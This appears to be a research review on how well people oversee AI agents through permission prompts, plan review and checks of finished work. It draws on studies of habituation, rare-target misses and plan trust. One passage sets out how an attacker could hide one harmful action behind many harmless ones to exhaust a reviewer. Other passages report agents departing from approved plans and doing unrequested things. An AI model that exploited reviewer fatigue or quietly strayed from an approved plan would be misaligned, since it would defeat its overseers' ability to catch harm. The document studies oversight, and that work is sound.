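- Chrome did not let users click through at all on some important sites, such as PayPal, so those cases dropped out of its figures. This could explain at most 15 of the 37 percentage points.
- Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit.
- The two browsers may have had different kinds of users, but this probably explained only a few points.

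The fourth explanation matters most for permission prompts. Suppose a user turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox shows two warnings, one for each site, and the user clicks through 50% of them. Chrome shows ten, one for each visit, and the user clicks through 90%. Similarly, an agent that asks before every run of the same test could have a higher approval rate than one that asks once, even if users behave the same way with both.

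Chrome users saw more warnings, which may also have caused real habituation. Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to the same sites, so they could not separate the two effects. Their Firefox sample for this warning was also small, with about 11,000 warnings from users of test versions, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome.

Google later redesigned the Chrome warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. People evidently don't ignore every warning, and a warning's design can make a large difference to whether they heed it.

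### Rare dangers

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for target objects in images of luggage, as airport screeners do. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants were four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1% of the images as when they appeared in half.

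Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during routine work than in that session.

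The effect is even larger for extremely rare targets. Players of a mobile game about airport security found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Researchers explain this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from other things (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before they report a target (their criterion). For example, suppose every command gives a user some feeling of danger, and this feeling is on average two standard deviations stronger for dangerous commands than for safe ones. If the user refuses every command that feels more dangerous than the midpoint between the two averages, they refuse 84% of the dangerous commands and 16% of the safe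 ones. If they raise their criterion by one standard deviation, their sensitivity stays the same, but they refuse only 50% of the dangerous commands and 2% of the safe ones.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that researchers published mainly their most striking results.

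The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that they were right to report nothing. Someone who approves a command usually sees the agent carry on without trouble, which may be the same kind of feedback.

This research may not apply to agents, because in most of the experiments people looked for an object in a picture, whereas a permission prompt requires them to judge a single command. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged one item at a time. When these people got no feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and they began to count more things as targets. So if users who don't see the results of their approvals miss rare dangers, rarity may not be the reason.

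Another experiment suggests a simpler cause, mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of the trials for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Participants missed the T more often when it was rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

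This conflicts with the usual account, but perhaps less than it seems to. Dewis and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, and the criterion tends to shift less without it. Both causes could operate in the same person. The difference matters in practice because fewer prompts might help a user whose mind wanders, while a user who has stopped expecting danger might also need an occasional planted example.

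### When skipping the check makes sense

A person can also decide that reading isn't worth the time. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a prompt properly, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading catches half of the dangerous ones. If a mistake takes an hour to repair, reading saves an average of 3,600 / 2,000 = 1.8 seconds per prompt, which is less than the ten seconds it takes. If a mistake would destroy 100 hours of work, reading saves an average of 180 seconds per prompt, which is far more than it takes. In this example, reading breaks even when a mistake would waste about five and a half hours.

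The same reasoning explains why raising one's criterion can be sensible. If one command in 100 is dangerous and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the user in the signal detection example should set a criterion so high that they catch only about 10% of the dangerous commands. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion is the midpoint, where they catch 84%. A low catch rate may therefore mean that the user cares about interruptions as much as accidents, or that someone else would be harmed by the accidents.

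Users can't easily do this calculation because they don't know how often a prompt is dangerous, and their experience tends to mislead them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 500 without reading has a 61% chance of encountering no dangerous ones. A user who encounters none saves well over an hour and comes to believe that approving without reading is safe.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to such incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards. But when rewards and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect, so higher stakes alone may not make people attentive.

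Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues also described making this trade-off, clicking through familiar prompts or skipping reviews when they were short of time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it doesn't show that someone trusts the agent more. A product that learned a user's preferences from such clicks could grant permissions the user never meant to give.

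Better agents make the problem worse in one respect, because users gain less from reading each prompt when dangerous actions are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which found that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate. This fits the prediction from aviation that people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable.

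A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, a user who replaces one agent with three that are each half as likely to cause damage has more accidents in total.

### Prompts that don't show what will happen

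Some people read the prompt and still can't tell what they are approving. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with at least six reports involving both.

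In one example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense script that checks whether the file exists, edits it and then searches it for both words. One option is to approve the script and not be asked again about the editing command it uses. A user who only wanted to change one word could easily give the agent standing permission to edit files with that command.

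Short commands can reveal even less. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file `setup.py`, and a user can't spot a harmful instruction in that file by reading the command. The prompt has the same weakness as the mode codes in a cockpit, because it names something and the user has to work out its effect.

These reports can't show how often uninformative prompts cause harm, because people mainly report cases that went wrong. The product survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests that such prompts are common. Most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, and some products only ask "Allow this action?" Requests to approve file edits give users more information, often by showing the changes, and so do requests to approve whole plans. That could partly explain why users reject plans more often.

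In Wauters's game, players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. But they approved `npm run analyze`, the threat they missed most often, 64.7% of the time. This command runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

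The game showed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt, but most players either didn't read it or didn't understand it. So adding information helps only if people look at it, and they may not look far from the button.

Sometimes a user understands a command and its effect but needs more information to decide whether to approve it. Players were almost evenly split over whether to let the agent read `.zshrc`, a file of personal settings for the command line. Some programmers keep passwords or access keys in that file and others keep nothing sensitive there, so the right answer can depend on what the user's own file contains.

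### Believing a request is necessary

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates reading a request from judging it correctly. The 205 participants trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share in each of 20 situations. In five of these, the researchers added data that the task did not need. They had asked participants about privacy beforehand to make them more careful, and each question included a warning that the assistant might collect too much.

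Participants had also chosen the data they thought a task required, so the researchers could compare their beliefs with the permissions they gave. Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognized it was unnecessary. Approvals based on the mistaken belief would look careless in a log, although the participants may have thought about each one.

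Participants also apparently based their decisions more on how sensitive the data seemed than on whether the task required it. They refused to share their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases where the task needed it, but shared the name of their workspace, which seems harmless, in 88.9% of cases where it was not needed.

Participants shared no real data. But 20 questions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the result shows that people grant unnecessary permissions even when they are fresh and have been told to be careful. Getting them to read every prompt would not solve this.

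### A reviewer with limited capacity

If attention runs out, asking a person about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have already reviewed:

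r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th on.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had judged to need approval or blocking. The guard does best by sending the reviewer an intermediate number of actions, because it lets dangerous ones through itself if it sends too few and wears the reviewer out before the dangerous ones arrive if it sends too many.

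| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action behind many harmless ones. Suppose a guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer whose attention starts to decline after 25 prompts. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has seen 44 prompts and misses the harmful one about 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer has seen 13 prompts after 50 actions and is still fully alert. The attacker would then need about 100 harmless actions for the attack to have any chance of working.

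These results follow from the formula, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. The actions were also deliberately hard to judge, which is why so many dangerous ones get through even at the best setting. He describes the result as a reason to run a study with human reviewers.

In Anthropic's trial, testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early on, so the model's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is far too optimistic. Their refusal rate then fell by more than two-thirds, which is close to the four-fifths decline in the model. If repeated prompts caused the drop, the model is roughly right about how much they wear reviewers down. To test that, a researcher would have to randomly assign how many prompts each person sees before the dangerous one.

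## Do people find faults in an agent's plan before it runs?

Unlike a permission prompt, which covers one action, a plan lets a user review the whole task before the agent starts. She can still fix a mistake at that point by typing a sentence, but whether she finds it depends partly on what the plan contains.

### What a plan can reveal

Ana asked for Saturday morning tickets for two adults and two children, for no more than 60 euros. Suppose the agent has misread the goal, and its plan includes the step "select four tickets for the planetarium show". Ana can find this error just by reading the plan on the screen.

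Suppose the plan has the same five steps as before (open the site, choose Saturday at ten, select tickets, enter details, check out), but the agent has dropped the price limit. Every step is correct, so to find the fault Ana has to compare the plan with her request and notice that the 60-euro limit is missing. Even then she can't be sure anything is wrong, because the limit could still be in the agent's context.

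An agent can also depart from a sound plan. If the ten o'clock slot sells out, the agent may book four in the afternoon instead. While entering Ana's details, it may tick the box for an annual membership. Ana would not learn about either action by studying the plan.

A longer plan would settle more of these choices in advance, but it takes more effort to read, and the agent would have to guess what is on pages it hasn't opened yet. Designers often choose short plans. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning mode for spreadsheets that limits the agent to seven one-sentence steps and tells it to leave out technical details.

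### Six errands with an imperfect assistant

The most detailed evidence on whether people find such faults comes from an experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The paper analysed the work of 248 people who each completed six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as setting an alarm.

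The researchers picked three tasks with faulty plans and three with correct ones. People in a pilot study had rated the tasks with faulty plans as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

The study had four groups of 60 to 64 participants. One group could edit the plans, one could supervise the execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Editors could add, delete, reword or split steps. Supervisors approved each action, gave feedback on it, or replaced it with one of their own. Everyone earned a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

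For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one. The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans and so all judged the same ones. The last column comes from the group that could neither edit nor supervise.

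| Task | Fault in the plan | People who distrusted the plan | Automatic runs that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | Both transactions are in one step | 16% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card debt | No step looks up the full card number | 16% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | The last step matches no available action | 6% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | None | 5% | 95% |
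| Book two flights | None | 14% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19% | 6% |

The published rates work out to distrust in 48 of 381 judgements of faulty plans and 48 of 381 judgements of correct plans, or about 13% of each. People's distrust therefore didn't indicate which plans were faulty. Being able to edit didn't help. In all four groups, people's trust matched the plan's correctness about half the time, the same rate as guessing when half the plans are faulty.

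These figures somewhat exaggerate how badly people did. The question was about the outcome, and 78% of the automatic runs of the credit card task succeeded, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. (The paper's appendix suggests the missing card number should have made the agent fail, so the scoring may have been lenient.) The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. People who trusted its plan counted as well calibrated because the plan was correct, but nearly all the automatic runs failed, usually because the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

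The currency task is the clearest test because its plan was certain to fail, yet 84% of people trusted it. The plan covered both transactions in a sensible order, but this agent performed only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone reading the plan with only common sense would see nothing wrong.

He and colleagues think people trusted the faulty plans because the plans looked plausible, with a clear structure and steps that covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". This explanation is likely but untested, since no participant saw the same faults in a less polished plan.

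### How editing made plans worse

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On the currency task, this helped a little, raising the plan's average quality from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale and the share of successful runs from zero to between 10 and 13%. Most people who had a button for splitting the step, and had learned when to use it, still left the fault in place.

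The correct plans already had the top quality rating of 5, so editing could only lower it, and their average fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the agent then ran unsupervised.

The paper doesn't trace these losses to particular edits, but deletions may explain some of them. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also removed everything listed under it, including times and dates the agent needed, and the editor lacked the undo function that participants asked for. Some participants also found the plans far too detailed, and anyone who shortened one could easily have removed something essential.

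Across all six tasks, 54% of runs succeeded when people did nothing, 53% when they only supervised, 47% when they only edited, and 56% when they did both. These differences were not statistically significant. Supervision clearly helped on the task about a trip to Japan, where people could reject the wrong itinerary when the agent selected it. Editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. It also lowered people's confidence in the plans but did not make people any better at telling which plans deserved confidence.

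### What depends on the old model

The success rates depend heavily on the agent's model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than those in current agents. Of 717 runs that began with a top-rated plan, He and colleagues found that 235 still went wrong. In nearly all of these, the model either filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A current model would probably make far fewer such errors on tasks this simple. If a user deleted a necessary date, it might also recover the date from the original request.

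Whether the currency plan is faulty depends on the harness, because an agent that could take several actions per step would have completed both transactions.

The results on trust depend less on the model, because participants were judging text, and newer models write text that is at least as plausible. Newer models' plans also contain fewer faults. If nearly all plans are correct, nearly all edits will be to plans that didn't need correcting. Users may still want to change them to suit their preferences, but the harm editing did on the alarm task would matter more often than the small gain it brought on the currency task.

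### Checking a plan against known rules

People judge plans better when they have all the information they need. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Participants knew the rules, the starting positions and the goal, so with patience they could follow the plan step by step and find any mistake.

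Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and their plans were correct half the time. One gave only a plan, one added an explanation, and one let the participant pick a line and have the model rewrite the plan from there.

| Planner | Plans judged correctly | When people decided |
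| --- | --- | --- |
| Search program | 88% | Before learning whether the plan was correct |
| Language model | 76% | Before learning whether the plan was correct |
| Language model with explanation | 88% | After learning whether the plan was correct, and why |
| Language model with rewriting | 69% | After the rewrite |

People wrongly rejected 12% of the search program's plans. If they rejected the language model's correct plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its faulty ones. That is far better than in the errands experiment, although the two groups judged very different plans.

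The improvement with explanations was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that explanations help people find faults. Each explanation began with the verdict, for example that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4. Chen and colleagues had prepared the explanations themselves, and every explanation was correct. People therefore did better mostly by accepting a correct answer, and they still misjudged about one plan in eight. An agent that could produce such reliable verdicts could use them to correct its plan before showing it to anyone.

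Letting people request a rewrite did not improve their judgements. Accuracy was slightly lower and trust slightly higher than with the plain language model, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan is better. The same model wrote both versions, so they had little reason to assume this. Ana could make the same mistake if she asked her agent to "double-check the plan" and got back a neater list.

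### Does the agent do what the plan lists?

Several of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked the plan instead of the finished work, assuming it accurately reflected what the agent had done. One had a procedure based on this idea, in which he settled the product requirements first, then the technical specification, the interface and the implementation plan, and finally a list of tasks that the model could "blindly follow".

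Plans are appealing because they are much quicker to read than code. But the agent writes the plan before it starts, so the plan can't show what happened later. Some products, such as the spreadsheet tool, update the plan by marking steps as done. The agent sets those marks itself, so a tick means only that the agent reported finishing the step.

The same interviews contain evidence against the shortcut. The developer with the elaborate procedure had learned "as a hard lesson" that a model can make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. Another noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things", including things he never asked for.

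Records of agents' work also show them departing from plans. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined coding agents whose standing instructions included a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it, and check the fix. Depending on the language model, agents skipped phases, changed their order, or did things not in the plan. DeepSeek models, for example, often tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code. Agents kept to the plan more closely in runs that solved the problem. This could mean following the plan helps, or that agents stray from it when a problem is hard.

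*From Plan to Action* also suggests why agents might depart from their plans more often in long tasks. The plan stays the same length while the agent's context fills with file contents, tool results and error messages, so the plan may influence the model less and less. If so, the shortcut is safest for small tasks, the kind the interviewed developers mostly delegated.

An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. Reproducing a bug before fixing it may be sensible even if the plan left that step out, and an agent that sticks to its plan after the ten o'clock slot has sold out will fail. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested current coding agents on long command-line tasks and found that giving them a correct plan in advance helped them avoid mistakes at the start, but the plan could not cover problems that appeared during the run. With a plan, Claude Code still needed people to step in an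 average of 2.1 times per task, compared with 2.4 times without one.

None of this evidence measures how often agents depart from plans that a user has approved. The standard plan in *From Plan to Action* came with the harness, and an agent might follow a plan more closely if a user had just discussed it. The evidence supports using a plan as a rough guide to which parts of the work to check, but not skipping the check, especially for details that the plan never mentioned.

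### Writing the plan together

Some designers try to make plans more useful by letting the user and the agent write them together, which they call co-planning. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the agent first asks a question if the request seems unclear. It then shows a list of steps, which the user can edit directly or by chatting, and starts work only after the user accepts the list. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, and changes the step.

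The harness also makes the agent follow the plan more closely than a basic loop does. It tracks the current step, and before each instruction a language model judges whether that step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan has stopped working, the agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. But the agent still chooses its own clicks within each step. In three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, half the plans had at most two steps.

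Twelve people spent an hour using Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes, and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Seven edited the agent's plans to add their own preferences. Four said that the agent followed its plans faithfully, while three complained that it ignored changes they had made. It also took Monday prices for someone who had asked for a weekend. One participant said she was "generally quite lenient on the plans" because she had no exact mental model of the system.

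As with a permission prompt, users must work out the effects of each step in a plan themselves. This is hardest for newcomers, who most need the plan's help.

The participants rated the system's usability at about 75 out of 100. Mozannar and colleagues did not plant faults in the plans or count how many faults people found. In a separate test, a language model simulated a user who had a human-written solution to each problem, and the share of problems solved rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks when the agent gave none, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better plans.

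Cocoa, a system for scientific researchers, lets people revise an agent's plan while the work is under way. Each step is assigned to either the agent or the user, and the user can run one step, look at the result, and then change the steps that follow. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) compared the system with an ordinary chat interface in a study of 16 researchers working on questions from their own projects. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than chat (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5). They found it about as easy to use, and its results no more useful.

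The researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, about a third. They made many of their changes after seeing the output of an earlier step. One researcher went back and told the agent to search particular journals and conferences, and another removed a step about self-driving cars because the topic had become a distraction. Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week and kept more steps for themselves, mostly those that involved judgement or original ideas.

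Running a plan in stages could help with faults that nobody can see in advance. Ana could let her agent go as far as the list of ticket types and discover there that her four-year-old gets in free. Stages would not help with a step that can't be undone, such as "check out", because she would have paid by the time she saw the result.

Feng and colleagues had no independent standard for which steps were wrong. A researcher may have edited a step because it was faulty or only because they preferred something else, and may have left other steps unedited without noticing their faults.

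Kumar and colleagues tested their planning mode by having 24 people build spreadsheets with and without it, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With planning, people answered the agent's questions at the start, made fewer corrections later, and liked the tool better. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good either way.

### Why people reject so many plans

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans. They may read plans much more carefully, but the gap could also arise with no difference in care, because a plan gives them many more things to object to than a single command does. If a user objects to 3% of an agent's individual choices and rejects any plan that contains one of them, they will accept 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of plans with 16 independent choices. This is a simplification, since real choices are not independent and plans vary in length.

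Rejecting a plan also causes little disruption, because the agent hasn't started work and the user has just typed the request and is probably still at the keyboard. Refusing a command partway through a task interrupts the work and may leave it half finished.

A user who rejects a plan to have it improved may still miss its worst fault. Suppose Ana rejects her agent's plan because she would rather go at eleven than at ten. The agent changes the time, and she reads and approves the new version without noticing that the last step is still "check out", which will cost her money. A log would record one rejection and one approval, so she would appear to have reviewed the plan carefully.

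The errands experiment shows that such a log can be misleading. Most people who could edit plans did so, but they left most of the currency plans broken and made some correct plans worse.

### The missing measurements

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring how well people find faults in plans. In the study, 214 people used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing a draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Asking about assumptions did most to stop people relying on the AI when they shouldn't, without adding to their mental effort, though participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

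A question about assumptions seems well suited to plans like Ana's because it concerns what the plan leaves out. But Ghosh and colleagues had participants judge the plan and the finished draft together. Participants who rejected the output may have found the problem in the draft, and Ana won't have a draft before her agent pays.

The other studies leave gaps of their own. He and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no judgement of trust, which doesn't reveal whether a person who distrusted a plan had found its actual fault. Chen and colleagues used a puzzle with fixed rules. The studies of co-planning measured how people felt and what they changed, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) looked at how Magentic-UI users verify its work through the trace. Among these studies, there is no direct measurement of:

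- how often people find a misread goal or a missing constraint in a realistic plan from a current agent, and how often they object to plans that are correct
- whether they can point to the fault, and whether their edit removes it
- how often agents depart from a plan that the user has read and approved
- whether reading a plan improves people's predictions of what the agent will do

The last of these would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could show people a plan like Ana's, ask them where the agent will stop, and then run the agent. Ana would answer that it stops at the payment page, and she would be wrong even though she had read the plan and understood every word.

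## Do people notice errors while an agent works or after it finishes?

Once Ana has approved a plan, she can follow the trace while the agent works, or do something else and check the result afterward. Either way, she is judging work she didn't do. Automation researchers have long argued that this makes errors harder to catch.

### Out of the loop

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The operators of an automated plant mostly step in when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than routine running requires. But automation takes away the practice that maintains their skill and leaves them with less idea of what the plant has been doing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

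A supervisor can lose track of a task within minutes and may catch up by looking at it again, whereas skill fades over months and isn't restored by another look.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left more to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they had to work without it. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from working on a problem to passively following the system's solution. The effect became known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

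In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments, including this one, that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, which is positive if a measure tends to rise with automation, negative if it tends to fall, and zero if there is no consistent direction. Tau reflects how consistent the change is, but not how large.

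| Measure | Average tau as automation increased |
| --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

People did better with more automation until it failed, and then they did worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, which computer-use agents do all the time.

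The evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. With two-sided tests, neither the drop in performance after a takeover nor the drop in awareness would be significant at the usual 5% level.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that these experiments could predict performance in complex work. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should develop principles by studying complex systems directly. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they looked for the lumberjack effect in expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses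 in the simulation, measures and results limited what the study could show.

This dispute matters less for Ana than for a plant operator. Nobody has trained her to supervise an agent, so she is more like the novices in most of the laboratory experiments. A bigger problem is that those experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. An agent that books the wrong day hasn't broken down in that sense, and Ana has to notice the mistake before she can correct it.

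### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested people in a situation closer to Ana's. They built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked box for agreeing to share their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

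In the oversight tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, let it continue if they approved, or skip the rest of the task if they didn't.

| Dark pattern | Caught when working alone | Caught when overseeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 67% | 20% |
| A confusingly worded checkbox | 55% | 18% |
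| A demand for personal information | 75% | 50% |
| An optional registration that looks compulsory | 60% | 75% |
| Important information in disguise | 80% | 67% |
| Average of the other 11 patterns | 10% | 2% |
| Average of all 16 patterns | 28% | 15% |

People avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often when overseeing, four equally often and two less often. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but that count seems to include the four ties. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one or two people could account for some of the differences.

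Operator itself probably accounts for much of the improvement. In an earlier phase of the study, without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the first five in the table. The result depended most on the person in those five cases, where overseers fell for the trap 46% of the time on average, compared with 67% for people working alone. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it did best of the six agents they tested. A worse agent would have left more for the overseers to catch.

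The overseers often avoided a dark pattern without noticing it. Many stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping had no consequences for them in the experiment, whereas Ana would end up without tickets. When asked afterwards, participants said they had noticed no dark patterns in 66% of the oversight tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Overseeing an agent therefore seems to have made people safer but slightly less likely to notice dark patterns.

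Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the agent's path and miss everything around it. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had checked only the tab it opened. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

Some of this tunnelling is harmless. A shopper who never sees a false claim that another product is about to sell out can't be rushed into buying it. But tunnelling can also hide a bad choice. One participant accepted the rubbish bags the agent had picked, then went back to the website, thought they might be too small, and said she would not have chosen them. If Ana watches her agent click on four tickets, she may overlook a cheaper family ticket two lines below.

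The display also made the task harder. Eight participants described switching between the two panels and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. But when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first. They did this during only eight short tasks, too few to wear most people down.

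### Checking code that passes its tests

Many users don't watch their agents work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked, and another said he did not go through much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

The researchers then tested how well people find errors in finished work when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Thirty-six people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

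In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. If a member paid 40 euros and got 40 back, the program would show a balance of 40 instead of zero. Anyone who tried such a case would see the error, but rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

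| What the participant did | Number of silent defects |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after checking for a relevant problem | 26 |
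| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the task required. Their most common failure was choosing a check that couldn't reveal the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant did better by noticing that the task required the program to ignore capital letters, but the supplied example never tested this. He tested it himself, and the program failed.

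In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a defect unresolved (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a team would learn very little about which code to recheck by asking its programmers how confident they were.

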